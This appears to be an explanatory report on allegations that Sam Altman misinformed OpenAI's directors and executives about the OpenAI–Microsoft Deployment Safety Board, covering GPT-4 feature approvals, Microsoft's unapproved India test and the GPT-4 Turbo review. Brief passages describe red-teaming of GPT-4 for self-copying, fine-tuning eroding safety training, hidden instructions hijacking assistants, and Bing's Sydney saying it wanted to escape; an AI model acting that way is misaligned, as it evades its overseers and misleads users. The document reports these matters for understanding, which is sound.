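# Altman's alleged misstatements about the OpenAI–Microsoft Deployment Safety Board

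## What was the Deployment Safety Board, and how did its decisions reach OpenAI's directors?

The Deployment Safety Board (DSB) was a joint panel of OpenAI and Microsoft that reviewed powerful AI models before either company released them. OpenAI's directors came to believe that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had misinformed them or others in three cases involving the DSB: its approval of new features for the language model GPT-4 in late 2022, a test of GPT-4 that Microsoft ran in India that year without the DSB's approval, and the DSB's 2023 review of GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper, updated version. No regulation required such reviews at the time, so the public relied on the companies' own checks, which depended on accurate reporting.

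### The nonprofit, the company and Microsoft

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit, and in 2019 it added a for-profit subsidiary to raise money for building large models. The nonprofit's directors governed the subsidiary and could dismiss the chief executive. Their duty was to put the mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity ahead of any investor's interests.

Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *OpenAI #12* (2025), a commentary on press accounts of the affair, that OpenAI once had nine directors. Three left without being replaced, leaving six by November 2023. Three of the six people responsible for supervising Altman worked at OpenAI: Altman himself; Greg Brockman, the company's president, who chaired the meetings; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The other three had no job at the company. Fortune (2023) listed them as Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora;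 Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who also worked at the RAND Corporation; and Helen Toner, a director of strategy at a Georgetown University research centre on security and technology. Sutskever later testified that he saw McCauley on OpenAI's premises about as often as the directors met.

Microsoft had worked with OpenAI since 2019 and supplied the supercomputers on which OpenAI developed its models. In January 2023 it announced a further, very large investment. Fortune (2023), which had seen documents on the deal, wrote that Altman's team would in effect hand control to Microsoft until OpenAI had repaid the capital and much more. That describes the deal's financial terms better than Microsoft's legal powers, since Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board and could not dismiss anyone at the company.

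Microsoft did have the models, though. In *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk*, OpenAI (2023) wrote that it gave the weights of its most powerful models to nobody outside the company except Microsoft. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever holds them can run the model and train it further. Microsoft put the models into its own products, including the Bing search engine, and sold access to them through its cloud service. A model could therefore reach the public through either company, and caution at OpenAI would prevent only OpenAI's own release. In a forum post, *OpenAI-Microsoft partnership*, an outside observer inferred from the behavior of Microsoft's Bing chatbot and the dates that it did not run on the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained with human feedback to behave well. This is a guess, but if it is right, a safety review by OpenAI alone would have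 examined a different model from the one Bing's users were using.

### What the two companies disclosed

Most public information about the DSB's procedure comes from OpenAI's paper and a longer one by Microsoft (2023). Both are dated 26 October 2023 and respond to a request from the British government ahead of its AI Safety Summit.

Microsoft wrote that the companies had set up the DSB's processes in 2021, well before any regulation or outside commitment called for them. Together they had defined "capability thresholds", levels of ability that trigger a review before a model's "first release or downstream deployment". Teams from both companies then prepared written files, which Microsoft called artefacts, recording how they had mapped, measured and managed the model's risks. The review also covered "model capability discovery", or finding out what the model could do. After the DSB had finished,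 Microsoft ran a separate safety review of the product built around the model, since a product can have safeguards that a bare model lacks.

OpenAI's few sentences about the DSB include the plainest statement of its power, that it "approves decisions by either party to deploy models above a certain capability threshold". The board had no say over whether to train a model. OpenAI added that GPT-4 "was the first eligible deployment".

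Microsoft, however, wrote that the DSB had reviewed "several" frontier models, including GPT-4. The two statements are consistent if other models went through the process after GPT-4 and before October 2023, but neither company named any. According to OpenAI, GPT-4 was the first model to which the DSB's rules applied, although the board had existed on paper since 2021. The DSB was therefore still handling its first model when the disputes over GPT-4's features and the test in India arose in late 2022.

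### GPT-4 on its way into Bing

The companies described GPT-4's path into Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot, more fully than any other example. Microsoft did not separate the work for the DSB's file from the work for its own later review, so the order of steps here follows the general procedure and is partly inferred.

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022. The model was above the agreed threshold, so neither company was supposed to deploy it without the DSB's approval. The companies then mapped its risks, mainly through red teaming, in which testers attack a system or try to draw harmful output from it. OpenAI brought in outside experts to test whether the model could help with chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons, help with hacking, cause harm through other software tools, or copy itself and gather resources. The weapons testers found that GPT-4 sometimes saved several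 hours in researching a question compared with a search engine, but that access to it alone was not enough to make a weapon. The model could explain some flaws in short pieces of code but did poorly at exploiting them. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested early versions for self-copying and found them ineffective at it. Meanwhile, Microsoft's teams tested the Bing application, both as attackers and as ordinary users who might come across something harmful.

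To measure the risks, Microsoft built metrics for users persuading the chatbot to break its rules, harmful content, and statements unsupported by the sources the chatbot had retrieved. It automated part of the scoring so it could repeat the tests whenever the product changed. To manage the risks, Microsoft added output filters, standing instructions to the model, links to source websites, and a cap on the length of each conversation. It also released the product in stages, beginning with a limited preview.

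The India test did not follow the order set out in the published procedure. Under that procedure, the DSB received a file on this kind of work and decided whether to approve it, and Microsoft then reviewed the finished product before users got it.

The DSB decided on written files, so it could be no better informed than those files were. Nathan Labenz, a podcast host who helped produce the evidence in them as a volunteer on the GPT-4 red team, wrote in Cognitive Revolution's *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?* that the project "wasn't up to par". He estimated that only half of the about 30 participants were engaged, and that most had little skill in prompting a model. This is one participant's view of one strand of the testing, and Labenz did not see the DSB's own work.

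Toner gave a similar impression under oath. The jury in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's turn to profit, watched her recorded deposition in May 2026, and The Verge covered it in a live blog of the trial (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). Toner compared making AI models to alchemy rather than chemistry, because people combine things and see what happens, with no settled way to test whether the result is safe. She said the methods of what Lopatto called "OpenAI's safety board", almost certainly the DSB, had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time, which implies that the early reviews, including GPT-4's, were more slapdash. Toner spoke as a director who had watched the process from outside. The live blog quotes only three or four words of her answer, so they are weak evidence.

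### Could it stop a release?

On paper, the DSB could block a deployment by withholding its approval. OpenAI's wording applies the approval requirement to "either party", so Microsoft was bound as well. Neither paper describes what should happen if a company deployed without approval. Microsoft had the weights and servers it needed to do so, and the DSB had only the approval rule to prevent it.

The companies' papers also do not name any DSB members or give the number of seats each company held. They contain no voting rule, no figure for the capability threshold and no list of decisions, so an outsider cannot tell whether the DSB ever refused a model. The forum post on the partnership similarly described the details as "opaque."

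The companies never published a definition of a deployment, and that omission matters most for what follows. Without a definition, it is unclear whether a new feature on an approved model needs fresh approval, whether a trial with a limited group of users in one country counts as a release, and whether a cheaper, updated version of an approved model needs its own review. Each of the three cases raises one of these questions. Microsoft's phrase "first release or downstream deployment" is broad enough to cover them all, but a busy manager could read it more narrowly. People could therefore honestly disagree about what the DSB had to review, though there is much less room to disagree about whether Altman correctly reported what the DSB, or anyone else, had decided.

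### What the directors heard, and from whom

Neither company mentioned OpenAI's directors in its account of the DSB, and the published procedure did not require the DSB to send the directors its decisions or files. In 2022 and 2023 the directors learned of the DSB's work from OpenAI's managers, mainly Altman. *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions* (The Star, 2023) describes a plan that OpenAI announced in December 2023, after Altman's firing and return, under which safety reports go to the directors, who can reverse the executives' decisions.

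*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, summarises the two cases from 2022, drawing on reporting by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal. Altman told the directors that the DSB had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, and Toner later learned that it had approved one. He told them nothing about the test in India. The second failure is harder to guard against, because directors can ask to see an approval they have been told about but have no reason to ask about a test they have never heard of.

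The same thing happened with ChatGPT, which probably never came before the DSB. OpenAI released it in November 2022 on an older model than GPT-4, so it needed no approval if GPT-4 was the first eligible deployment. It was still the most important release in the company's history. According to Robertson and colleagues, Toner testified that she found out about it from screenshots on Twitter. She was not surprised, because she was used to the directors "not being very informed about things", and she concluded that Altman was not motivated to help them oversee the company. Shivon Zilis, who was a director at the time and is close to Musk, testified that all the directors had voiced "extreme concern" about the lack of notice. According to TechCrunch's report *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, McCauley told the court of concerns that Altman was not forthcoming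 enough for OpenAI's unusual structure to function.

McCauley seems right that part-time directors above a fast-moving company need a chief executive who volunteers bad news, but OpenAI's directors did not depend wholly on Altman. Brockman and Sutskever, who were also directors, worked at OpenAI every day. Labenz, alarmed by what GPT-4 would do before its safety training, approached one of the directors and urged them to try the model. In autumn 2023 Sutskever gave D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner a 52-page memo on Altman's conduct. However, these channels were informal, and the memo came about a year after the events of 2022. The directors also had the authority to require regular reports directly from the DSB, which would have made Altman's candour much less important.

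### Where the accounts come from

When the directors fired Altman in November 2023, they said publicly only that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Toner said more in a May 2024 podcast, including the story about ChatGPT and Twitter (Fortune, 2024), and fuller accounts came later.

Hagey's article, which covers all three cases, appeared in the Wall Street Journal in March 2025. It was an excerpt from *The Optimist*, her book about Altman, which was published that May. The Batch describes the article as based on insider accounts. Mowshowitz inferred from its content and timing that Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer at the time of the events, was presumably a key source. According to the article, many of the complaints about Altman rested on screenshots of Murati's messages, which Sutskever had collected.

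In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published an investigation of Altman in the New Yorker. It ran to 16,000 words, according to *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026), a podcast interview about the piece. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) reported that it draws on memos by OpenAI staff, including Sutskever and Dario Amodei, who now runs the rival company Anthropic. Only Sutskever's memo can tell us much about the DSB, because Amodei left OpenAI around the end of 2020, before the board existed. Amodei's notes from that period are relevant to Altman's reputation for honesty but can't show what Altman said about the DSB.

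The May 2026 trial testimony has the advantage of being given under oath, with questions from both sides. Besides Toner and McCauley, the jury heard from Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee, who testified about the India test and the DSB. Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, reported that Musk's lawyers had called her. Musk owns a competing AI company, and Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported OpenAI's argument that the suit was mainly an attempt to undermine a competitor. Musk's interest affected which questions the witnesses were asked, though it does not make their testimony wrong.

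These three bodies of evidence are also less independent than they look. Sutskever testified that most or all of the screenshots in his memo came from Murati, so where Hagey, the New Yorker and the memo agree about GPT-4 Turbo, they may all be repeating her account. Toner was the one who checked Altman's statement about the GPT-4 features.

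## What were the directors told in late 2022 about GPT-4's approvals and the test in India?

At a meeting in winter 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the DSB had approved three new features for GPT-4, but Toner found that it had approved one. Around the same time, an OpenAI employee told Tasha McCauley, as she left a directors' meeting, about a breach in India that Altman had not mentioned. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, so "winter 2022" must mean the last weeks of that year or the start of 2023, before GPT-4's public release in March.

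Altman is accused of saying something untrue about the features, which Toner could check against documents. He is also accused of not telling the directors about the test in India. The second complaint is harder to judge, because his silence was a fault only if he knew about the test and could see that the directors would want to hear about it.

### Three features, one approval

According to Al-Sibai's *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI*, Keach Hagey's account of the approvals draws on dozens of interviews with insiders. In Mowshowitz's summary of that account, Altman "explicitly claimed" that the DSB had approved all three enhancements. Toner asked for the paperwork and found an approval for only one of them. If Altman did make that explicit claim, it leaves less room for misunderstanding than a general assurance that the safety reviews were going well. But no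 minutes of the meeting appear to be public, so outsiders can't check the summary against what he said.

Hagey gave the number of features, while Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, in the New Yorker, named two, fine-tuning by customers and the deployment of GPT-4 as a personal assistant. The accounts are consistent if these were the two features that the DSB had not approved and it had approved a third, unnamed feature.

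A safety panel would have good reason to look at either of them. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a customer's own data to change its behaviour. Customers can therefore turn the one model that testers examined into many others. A customer's version may comply with requests that the original refused, even if the customer meant no harm, because training on a narrow set of examples can weaken the effects of the earlier safety training. OpenAI's red team had tested the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI built, and its results were of little use for judging versions that did not exist yet. The DSB would have needed to know what data OpenAI would accept from customers and whether anyone would test the altered models.

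A personal assistant may use the same model as a chatbot, but it typically also reads a person's messages and files and acts on their behalf, for instance by sending emails. A user can ignore a chatbot's bad answer, but an assistant may send a mistaken email before the user can stop it. Strangers can also try to control the assistant by hiding instructions in web pages or messages it will read. Tests of a model that only answers questions would miss much of this.

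The lack of a published definition of a deployment leaves it arguable whether new features needed their own approval, but that does not help Altman much here. On Hagey's account he told the directors that the DSB had approved the features, which is an odd thing to say about features that one thinks need no approval. (The later dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, by contrast, is about whether a review was required in the first place.)

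There is fairly good evidence that Altman's statement was wrong. Toner checked it against documents at the time, and the DSB worked from written files, so any approval should have been recorded. There is much less evidence that Altman knew it was wrong. He may have mistaken an unfinished review for a finished one, or repeated what a subordinate had told him. The DSB was handling its first model, and an honest executive could have lost track of which features it had approved. Lying would also have been risky, since any director could ask to see the approvals, and one did. But the error was convenient for a chief executive who wanted to release products, and executives normally check a claim about three controversial features before making it to the board.

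In a 2024 podcast interview covered by Fortune, Toner said of the directors' concerns in general that Altman could always produce "some kind of innocuous-sounding explanation of why it wasn't a big deal". It is not publicly known whether or how he explained the two missing approvals.

Neither Altman nor OpenAI appears to have answered this charge in public. The closest thing to a reply is Altman's testimony in *Musk v. Altman* in May 2026. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo asked whether Altman was trustworthy, and Altman said, "I believe so." Asked whether he always told the truth, he replied, "I'm sure there are some times in my life when I did not," according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). Almost anyone could truthfully say that, so it isn't evidence about the DSB charge.

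### What Microsoft tested in India

In 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on users in India, as part of a new version of Bing, without the DSB's approval. Elizabeth Warren and Lori Trahan (2024), two members of the US Congress, reported these facts in a letter to Altman and described the testing as secret. They called the DSB "OpenAI's safety board", though it belonged to both companies. Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet that covered the New Yorker's investigation, also reported that India was GPT-4's first test market and that the users did not know. Neither company seems to have disclosed how many people took part or how long the trial ran.

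The chatbot was Sydney, according to Mowshowitz. Most people know that name from February 2023, when the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose published a conversation in which Bing's new chatbot said that it was called Sydney, wanted to escape the search engine and was in love with him. About a week after Roose's column, Fortune (2023) reported that users in India had apparently come across Sydney months earlier. Futurism found that by late November 2022 some of the testers were complaining on Microsoft's question-and-answer forum about behaviour that sounded much like what Roose later described.

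The complaints about Sydney may have come from the unapproved test, since the dates fit, but they do not show which model the users were talking to. Sydney was a code name for a product that Microsoft ran on more than one model over the years. In February 2023 a Microsoft spokesperson told Semafor that the company had begun testing "a chat feature based on earlier models" in India in late 2020, well before GPT-4 existed. Microsoft's own later admission is better evidence that GPT-4 was involved.

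### Who broke the rule, and what Altman knew

The approval rule also bound Microsoft, which ran the test, so the breach was primarily Microsoft's. Microsoft could perhaps have argued that a limited trial was not a deployment, but it does not seem to have done so publicly. The OpenAI employee who approached McCauley clearly considered the test a breach.

According to Madhyamam, OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test in India, and Microsoft went ahead without clearance. In June 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft to move slowly in building GPT-4 into Bing, because reducing the inaccurate and strange responses might take time, and that Microsoft had pressed on (relayed in Lokmat Times' *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing*, 2023). That warning concerned Bing's chatbot in general, so it makes the claim about India more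 believable but doesn't confirm it.

Mowshowitz, by contrast, writes in his list of the article's key facts that Altman "allowed" Microsoft to launch the test. The word implies that Altman could have prevented it, which is doubtful because Microsoft had GPT-4's weights and its own servers. Altman could have protested, or asked OpenAI's directors to protest, and perhaps threatened to hold back future models. If OpenAI did advise against the test, "allowed" is unfair to the company, at least as a description of what happened before the test began.

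What Altman should have told the directors afterwards depends on whether he knew about the test when he met them, and the reporting is unclear on this. Madhyamam reported that OpenAI had advised against the test, but also that nobody disclosed it to OpenAI's leadership at the time. Taken literally, these claims are hard to reconcile, since somebody at OpenAI must have known of the plan to advise against it. "Leadership" most likely means the directors, because the article then describes McCauley learning of the test informally and Altman not raising it in the meeting. Alternatively, more junior staff may have given the advice, and Altman may have heard about the test later or not at all.

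Altman probably knew about the test in India by the time of the meeting. An employee knew about it and called it a breach. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, told the New Yorker that the incident was "kind of completely ignored", which suggests that people inside the company were aware of it and that little followed. Altman was chief executive and handled the relationship with Microsoft, so it would be strange if he were among the last to hear that Microsoft had tested OpenAI's most advanced model on the public. This is still an inference from what other people knew. A message to or from Altman about the test, dated before the meeting, would be far stronger evidence, but none has become public.

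If Altman knew about the test in India, it is hard to think of much about the DSB that the directors had more reason to hear, because OpenAI's main partner had just ignored the DSB's rules on the first model they covered. He might have seen it as an operational matter, since it was a small trial that another company ran and OpenAI had opposed, and directors do not want to hear about every such matter. Altman was also not the only person who could have told them. If people at the company were talking about India, Brockman or Sutskever might have heard too. But the chief executive had the clearest duty to report it, so the complaint is about him.

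As with the approvals, Altman does not appear to have given a public explanation, though he may have a good one. The directors found out because one employee decided to mention it to McCauley as she was leaving.

### How the test became public

The public did not learn of the test for about another year and a half. During that time, Microsoft made several statements about Bing that did not mention it. The company told Futurism, much as it had told Semafor, that Sydney was an old code name for a feature based on earlier models. When OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023, Microsoft confirmed that Bing had been running on it for the past five weeks (Fortune, 2023). It wrote that anyone who had used the new Bing in that time had "already experienced an early version of this powerful model". Some people in India had used an early version several months before that. In October 2023, Microsoft wrote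 that it had used the DSB's review process for GPT-4.

A careful reader of all these statements would have concluded that the DSB reviewed GPT-4 before any member of the public used it. Yet each statement can be defended as literally true, since the chat tests in India did begin with earlier models, Bing had run on GPT-4 for those five weeks, and GPT-4 did go through a DSB review at some point.

Daniel Kokotajlo contradicted that picture in a New York Times article by Kevin Roose on 4 June 2024. Kokotajlo had worked in OpenAI's governance division and helped organise a group of current and former employees who published an open letter about safety and the right to speak up. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had announced that it would stop enforcing agreements under which, according to Warren and Trahan, departing employees could lose their vested equity if they criticised the company. Such agreements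 help explain why the test had stayed out of the press even though several insiders knew about it.

According to Madhyamam, Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw told the newspaper that the tests in India had not involved GPT-4. The denial stood for a short while and influenced how people saw the whole affair. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* warned that anyone hoping for jaw-dropping allegations would be disappointed. It reported that Kokotajlo's only specific complaint was that some staff thought Microsoft had put an updated GPT-4 into Bing before testing it properly. Microsoft said this had not happened.

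Microsoft then reversed itself and admitted that it had used an early version of GPT-4 in India before the DSB approved it. Warren and Trahan paraphrased both the denial and the admission and cited Roose's article of 4 June for both, which suggests that the newspaper updated the article after Microsoft changed its account. The admission came no later than 8 August 2024, the date of their letter. Madhyamam placed it after the New Yorker's investigation of April 2026, which cannot be right for the first admission, although Microsoft may well have confirmed the facts again to the magazine.

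It is unclear why Microsoft initially denied the test. Shaw's denial matched the line about "earlier models" that Microsoft had been giving since February 2023, so he may have been repeating what the company had said before. Microsoft may also have been deliberately trying to hide the test. The one concrete allegation that Platformer had found underwhelming was correct, and a journalist who relied on Microsoft's word that week would have reported that it was false.

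Warren and Trahan followed up by asking Altman to describe every occasion on which an OpenAI product had bypassed safety protocols, state the capability threshold that triggered a DSB review, and explain how the DSB reached its decisions. No answers seem to have been published, though they would settle much of what is still disputed.

### How much the India test mattered

No one has reported that the test harmed anybody in India. Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches* (2026) notes that Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, raised the incident at the trial as an example of the company's shift from research towards products. According to TechCrunch's fuller report from the courtroom, Campbell did not think the model itself had posed a great risk. She worried about the precedent, since companies would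 need safety procedures that people reliably followed once the models became more powerful.

Musk's side called Campbell as a witness, but some of her testimony went against it, including her concession that the risk was low. According to the Business Insider report quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman Had a Bad Day In Court*, she also testified that Musk's own company, xAI, probably had a worse approach to safety than OpenAI, and that she had supported Altman's return in 2023 because she feared OpenAI would otherwise fall apart. This testimony makes her view of the test more credible than a partisan's would be, but it does not show that she knew first-hand how the test came about.

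Mowshowitz thinks the damage was larger. He argues that records of Sydney's behaviour ended up in the text on which companies train later models, so deploying it "plausibly had permanent effects on all future AIs". That may be true, but his argument applies mostly to the February 2023 launch, which produced the Sydney conversations that filled newspapers and the internet. A few complaints on a support forum in November 2022 would have added very little to anyone's training data.

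The February launch also makes it hard to claim that a DSB review would have protected the Indian users. Going by Microsoft's general account, the DSB had reviewed GPT-4 by then, but the chatbot still told a columnist that it wanted to escape. A review in the autumn might have passed the same model with the same faults. Campbell's argument still holds, because it does not depend on the model having been dangerous. Nobody has good reason to be very confident that a model is safe before it has been reviewed, and a company that skips the review whenever it feels confident will eventually skip one that it needed.

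David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk as an expert on nonprofits, made a similar point when asked about claims that products had been released without a safety review or the directors' full awareness. He said that "if the CEO is withholding that information, it's a big problem", according to the report that Slashdot quotes. He also said that directors could not accept a skipped review of GPT-4 Turbo, even if the model turned out to be safe. The same reasoning applies to the test in India, though Schizer does not seem to have applied it there.

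Schizer's opinion is only modest evidence of what happened. He charged $1,500 an hour and estimated that he had earned between $300,000 and $375,000 from the case, Piedmont Exedra reported, and Molo asked him to assume that Musk's version of events was true when answering. He did not claim to know what Altman had told anyone. OpenAI responded with its own experts, including the Harvard law professor John Coates, who called Schizer's testimony repeatedly in error or flatly wrong. But the criticisms from Coates that Local News Matters reported were about whether OpenAI's nonprofit had got a fair deal in its transactions with Microsoft and with its own subsidiary, not about the fairly ordinary claim that a chief executive should tell directors when a safety review has not happened.

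That claim had some practical weight in late 2022, because Microsoft's new investment in OpenAI came within weeks, in January 2023. Directors considering closer ties with Microsoft had an obvious reason to want to know that it had just tested OpenAI's best model on the public without the approval both companies had agreed to require.

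## Did Altman falsely say that GPT-4 Turbo needed no safety review?

According to Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer at the time, Altman told her in 2023 that the company's legal department had said GPT-4 Turbo did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board (DSB). Murati asked Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and his account did not match Altman's. She then made sure the model went through the DSB. Altman's statement was probably wrong, but it is much harder to tell whether he knew that.

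This dispute differs from the one over the GPT-4 features because Altman was talking to Murati, an executive who worked for him, rather than to the directors, and the question was whether the DSB had to review the model at all. No director is reported to have heard him say it. The directors learned of the conversation from Murati's account, largely through a memo that Sutskever wrote for them.

### Murati's testimony

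The jury in *Musk v. Altman* watched Murati's video deposition on 6 May 2026. Peters (2026) reports in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*, published in The Verge, that a lawyer asked Murati whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth about the legal department, and she said, "No." She spoke of "misalignment" between Kwon and Altman and said she had confirmed that they were telling her different things. She said she sent the model through the DSB to be safe.

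Peters does not name the model, but it was almost certainly GPT-4 Turbo. Sutskever's memo has a section headed "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB", and OpenAI's lawyer called the episode described there "the Turbo matter" when she questioned him about it.

Peters writes that Altman lied to Murati, but Murati doesn't quite say that in the quoted testimony. A person can fail to tell the truth by being mistaken, and "misalignment" can mean that two colleagues disagree. The quoted testimony also doesn't include Kwon's own words. He may have told Murati that the model did need a review, or only that he had never said it didn't. Either answer would contradict Altman, but only the first would mean that Altman was also wrong about whether the model needed a review.

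Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*, retold the exchange from The Verge's report and wrote that Altman had falsely claimed that lawyers "greenlit" leapfrogging the safety procedure. This wording makes Altman's alleged statement sound worse than it was, because it suggests he said lawyers had allowed OpenAI to skip a required review, rather than that they had said no review was required.

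But Murati clearly thought the episode was typical of Altman. She was concerned that he would tell one person one thing and somebody else "completely the opposite", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust among top executives*. She called her criticism "completely management related" and complained that Altman made a hard job harder. She does not seem to have claimed that he put the public at risk over GPT-4 Turbo.

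Murati may be biased against Altman, since she now runs a competing company, Thinking Machines Lab, and had been unhappy with him for some time. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) describes a September 2022 document in which she complained of constant panic and shifting priorities, and asked Altman to bring his concerns to her directly. But she backed his return after the directors fired him, and she collected her screenshots before she had a rival company to promote. She also says she acted on her doubts at the time by sending the model for review, which OpenAI and Microsoft could check against the DSB's files.

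### How the story reached the directors

Sutskever described the memo's origins in his deposition on 1 October 2025. He had been discussing Altman's conduct with D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, and one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. Sutskever put together a document that opened by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He sent it to the three by disappearing email because he was afraid it would leak. He did not send it to Altman, who he thought would "find a way" to make the discussions "disappear".

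The lawyers who questioned Sutskever said the memo was 52 pages long, but some descriptions give about 70. Sutskever also sent the directors a separate memo criticising Brockman, so the larger number may cover more than one document, though this is a guess because the length of the Brockman memo is not public. Sutskever's lawyers had a copy of that memo, and Musk's side complained at the end of the deposition that it had not received one.

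Sutskever's memo made a case for dismissing Altman. He testified that he thought dismissal was the right response and that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. The GPT-4 Turbo story may still be true, but the directors received it from someone who had already made up his mind, in a document that Altman had no chance to answer. Going by Sutskever's testimony, Kwon had no chance to answer it either.

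### What Sutskever had checked

Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, questioned Sutskever about the section on the DSB. He agreed that all its screenshots came from Murati. He had not spoken to Kwon about the matter. When Eddy asked whether Kwon had been disturbed by his discussions with Altman, Sutskever said that he "got this information from Mira" and believed it. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB.

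Eddy then asked whether Altman had supported or opposed sending the model to the DSB. Sutskever answered that in hindsight he hadn't known, though "back then, I thought I knew it." He said that no new facts had changed his view, but that he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge."

That admission is damaging to Sutskever as the memo's author, because the heading accused Altman of lying about Kwon's opinion and Sutskever had not asked Kwon, who worked at the same company, what his opinion was. When Eddy asked why he had not approached the various people named in the memo, Sutskever said that it hadn't occurred to him, rather than giving a respectable reason such as fear of a leak.

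Sutskever also did not check other claims in the memo with the people involved. He wrote that Altman had been pushed out of Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman used to run, for similar behaviour. He had heard this from Murati, who was relaying a conversation with Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive, and he never asked Lightcap about it. He also wrote that Brockman was essentially fired from the payments company Stripe. Murati had told him this too, and he did not check with Brockman, who sat on the board with him.

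The memo suggested people for the directors to talk to, including the OpenAI employees Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder. Sutskever did not know whether anyone had contacted them, and he recalled no discussion with the other directors about doing so, though they could have made calls without telling him. The directors did speak to Murati. According to Field, Toner testified that these conversations were a significant factor in their decision to fire Altman. So the directors had more than Sutskever's word about Murati's complaints, but Murati could not provide the missing account from Kwon or Altman.

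Sutskever had some reason to testify in OpenAI's favour. He believed that the company was probably paying his legal fees, and he still had a financial interest in it. Heath (2026), in *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams*, a review of the unsealed evidence, reports that Sutskever's vested shares were worth $4 billion in November 2023. His concessions about GPT-4 Turbo are still believable, because they embarrass him more than they help Altman and he did not withdraw the accusation.

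Eddy's questions also don't discredit the screenshots themselves. If Murati took a screenshot of a message in which Kwon gave his view, it is good evidence of what Kwon thought, no matter who passed it on or how little Sutskever did to check it. Second-hand evidence is a much bigger problem where the memo relies on Murati's memory of something she heard, as with the claim about Y Combinator.

### What McCauley added

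The transcript of McCauley's deposition, which is sometimes treated as further confirmation, is weaker than Business Insider's account of it. Business Insider reported her as testifying that Altman had been dishonest about the launch of GPT-4 Turbo, and that he had fostered a "culture of lying and culture of deceit" which spread to other leaders. In the transcript, a lawyer listed incidents that had counted against Altman and asked her to confirm each one. In the extract that Heath published, the lawyer asked about Altman's "misrepresentation" that the legal department had told him GPT-4 Turbo needed no safety review. McCauley replied, "Yes, that — that we saw screenshots to that effect."

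The lawyer questioning McCauley introduced the word "misrepresentation", and she said she agreed because of the screenshots. Her answer is good evidence that the directors saw the screenshots and took them seriously. It adds almost nothing on whether Altman misreported what the lawyers said, because she was relying on the same material from Murati that Sutskever used. Murati, Sutskever and McCauley all testified under oath against Altman on this point, but only Murati took part in the events.

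The same list of incidents included the three GPT-4 enhancements and the India test as separate items, and McCauley confirmed each of them separately.

### Did GPT-4 Turbo skip its review?

According to Piedmont Exedra, Musk's lawyer, Molo, asked the nonprofit expert Schizer on 7 May to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. But the day before, the jury had heard Murati say that she made sure the model went through the DSB.

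The first half of Molo's assumption is hard to reconcile with that testimony. Murati's quoted testimony gives no dates, so OpenAI may have released the model before the DSB had finished its review, and she and Molo could both be partly right. But no witness is reported to have said this, and Murati was in a much better position than Molo to know. Unless better evidence emerges, we should assume that the DSB did review GPT-4 Turbo. In that case, Schizer's opinion that directors cannot accept a skipped review doesn't apply here, though his objection to a chief executive who gives people false information about safety reviews still does.

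This also limits the harm the statement could have done. Murati did not take Altman's word, so the legal department's supposed opinion did not keep the model from the DSB. A less careful technology chief might not have questioned him.

### Could it have been a misunderstanding?

Altman might have misunderstood Kwon. Lawyers tend to give conditional answers, and a busy chief executive can easily turn "it may not need a review if it's no more capable than GPT-4" into "legal says it doesn't need one". Murati's talk of misalignment is consistent with this reading. A deliberate lie is also less likely because Altman must have known that Murati could expose it by asking Kwon.

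Altman may also have been citing somebody other than Kwon. Murati and McCauley both testified that he attributed the view to the legal department, and only the memo's heading ties it to Kwon by name. Eddy asked Sutskever whether he was sure that Kwon was general counsel at the time, and Sutskever could not remember Kwon's title. Kwon is now OpenAI's chief strategy officer. If he had already left the top legal job, or if a more junior lawyer had advised Altman, Altman might have reported the department's view accurately even if Kwon disagreed with it. Eddy's question is not evidence that Kwon had changed jobs, and nobody has named another lawyer who gave such advice. But OpenAI could easily test this possibility, because it knows who held which job and could ask its lawyers what they told Altman.

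Murati, however, said no when asked whether Altman had told the truth. She had heard Altman's statement and Kwon's answer, knew both men well, and could have told the court that there had been a mix-up. Her judgement should carry some weight, though the question was about her own understanding and she could not know for certain what Altman was thinking.

### Could Altman have been right about the rule?

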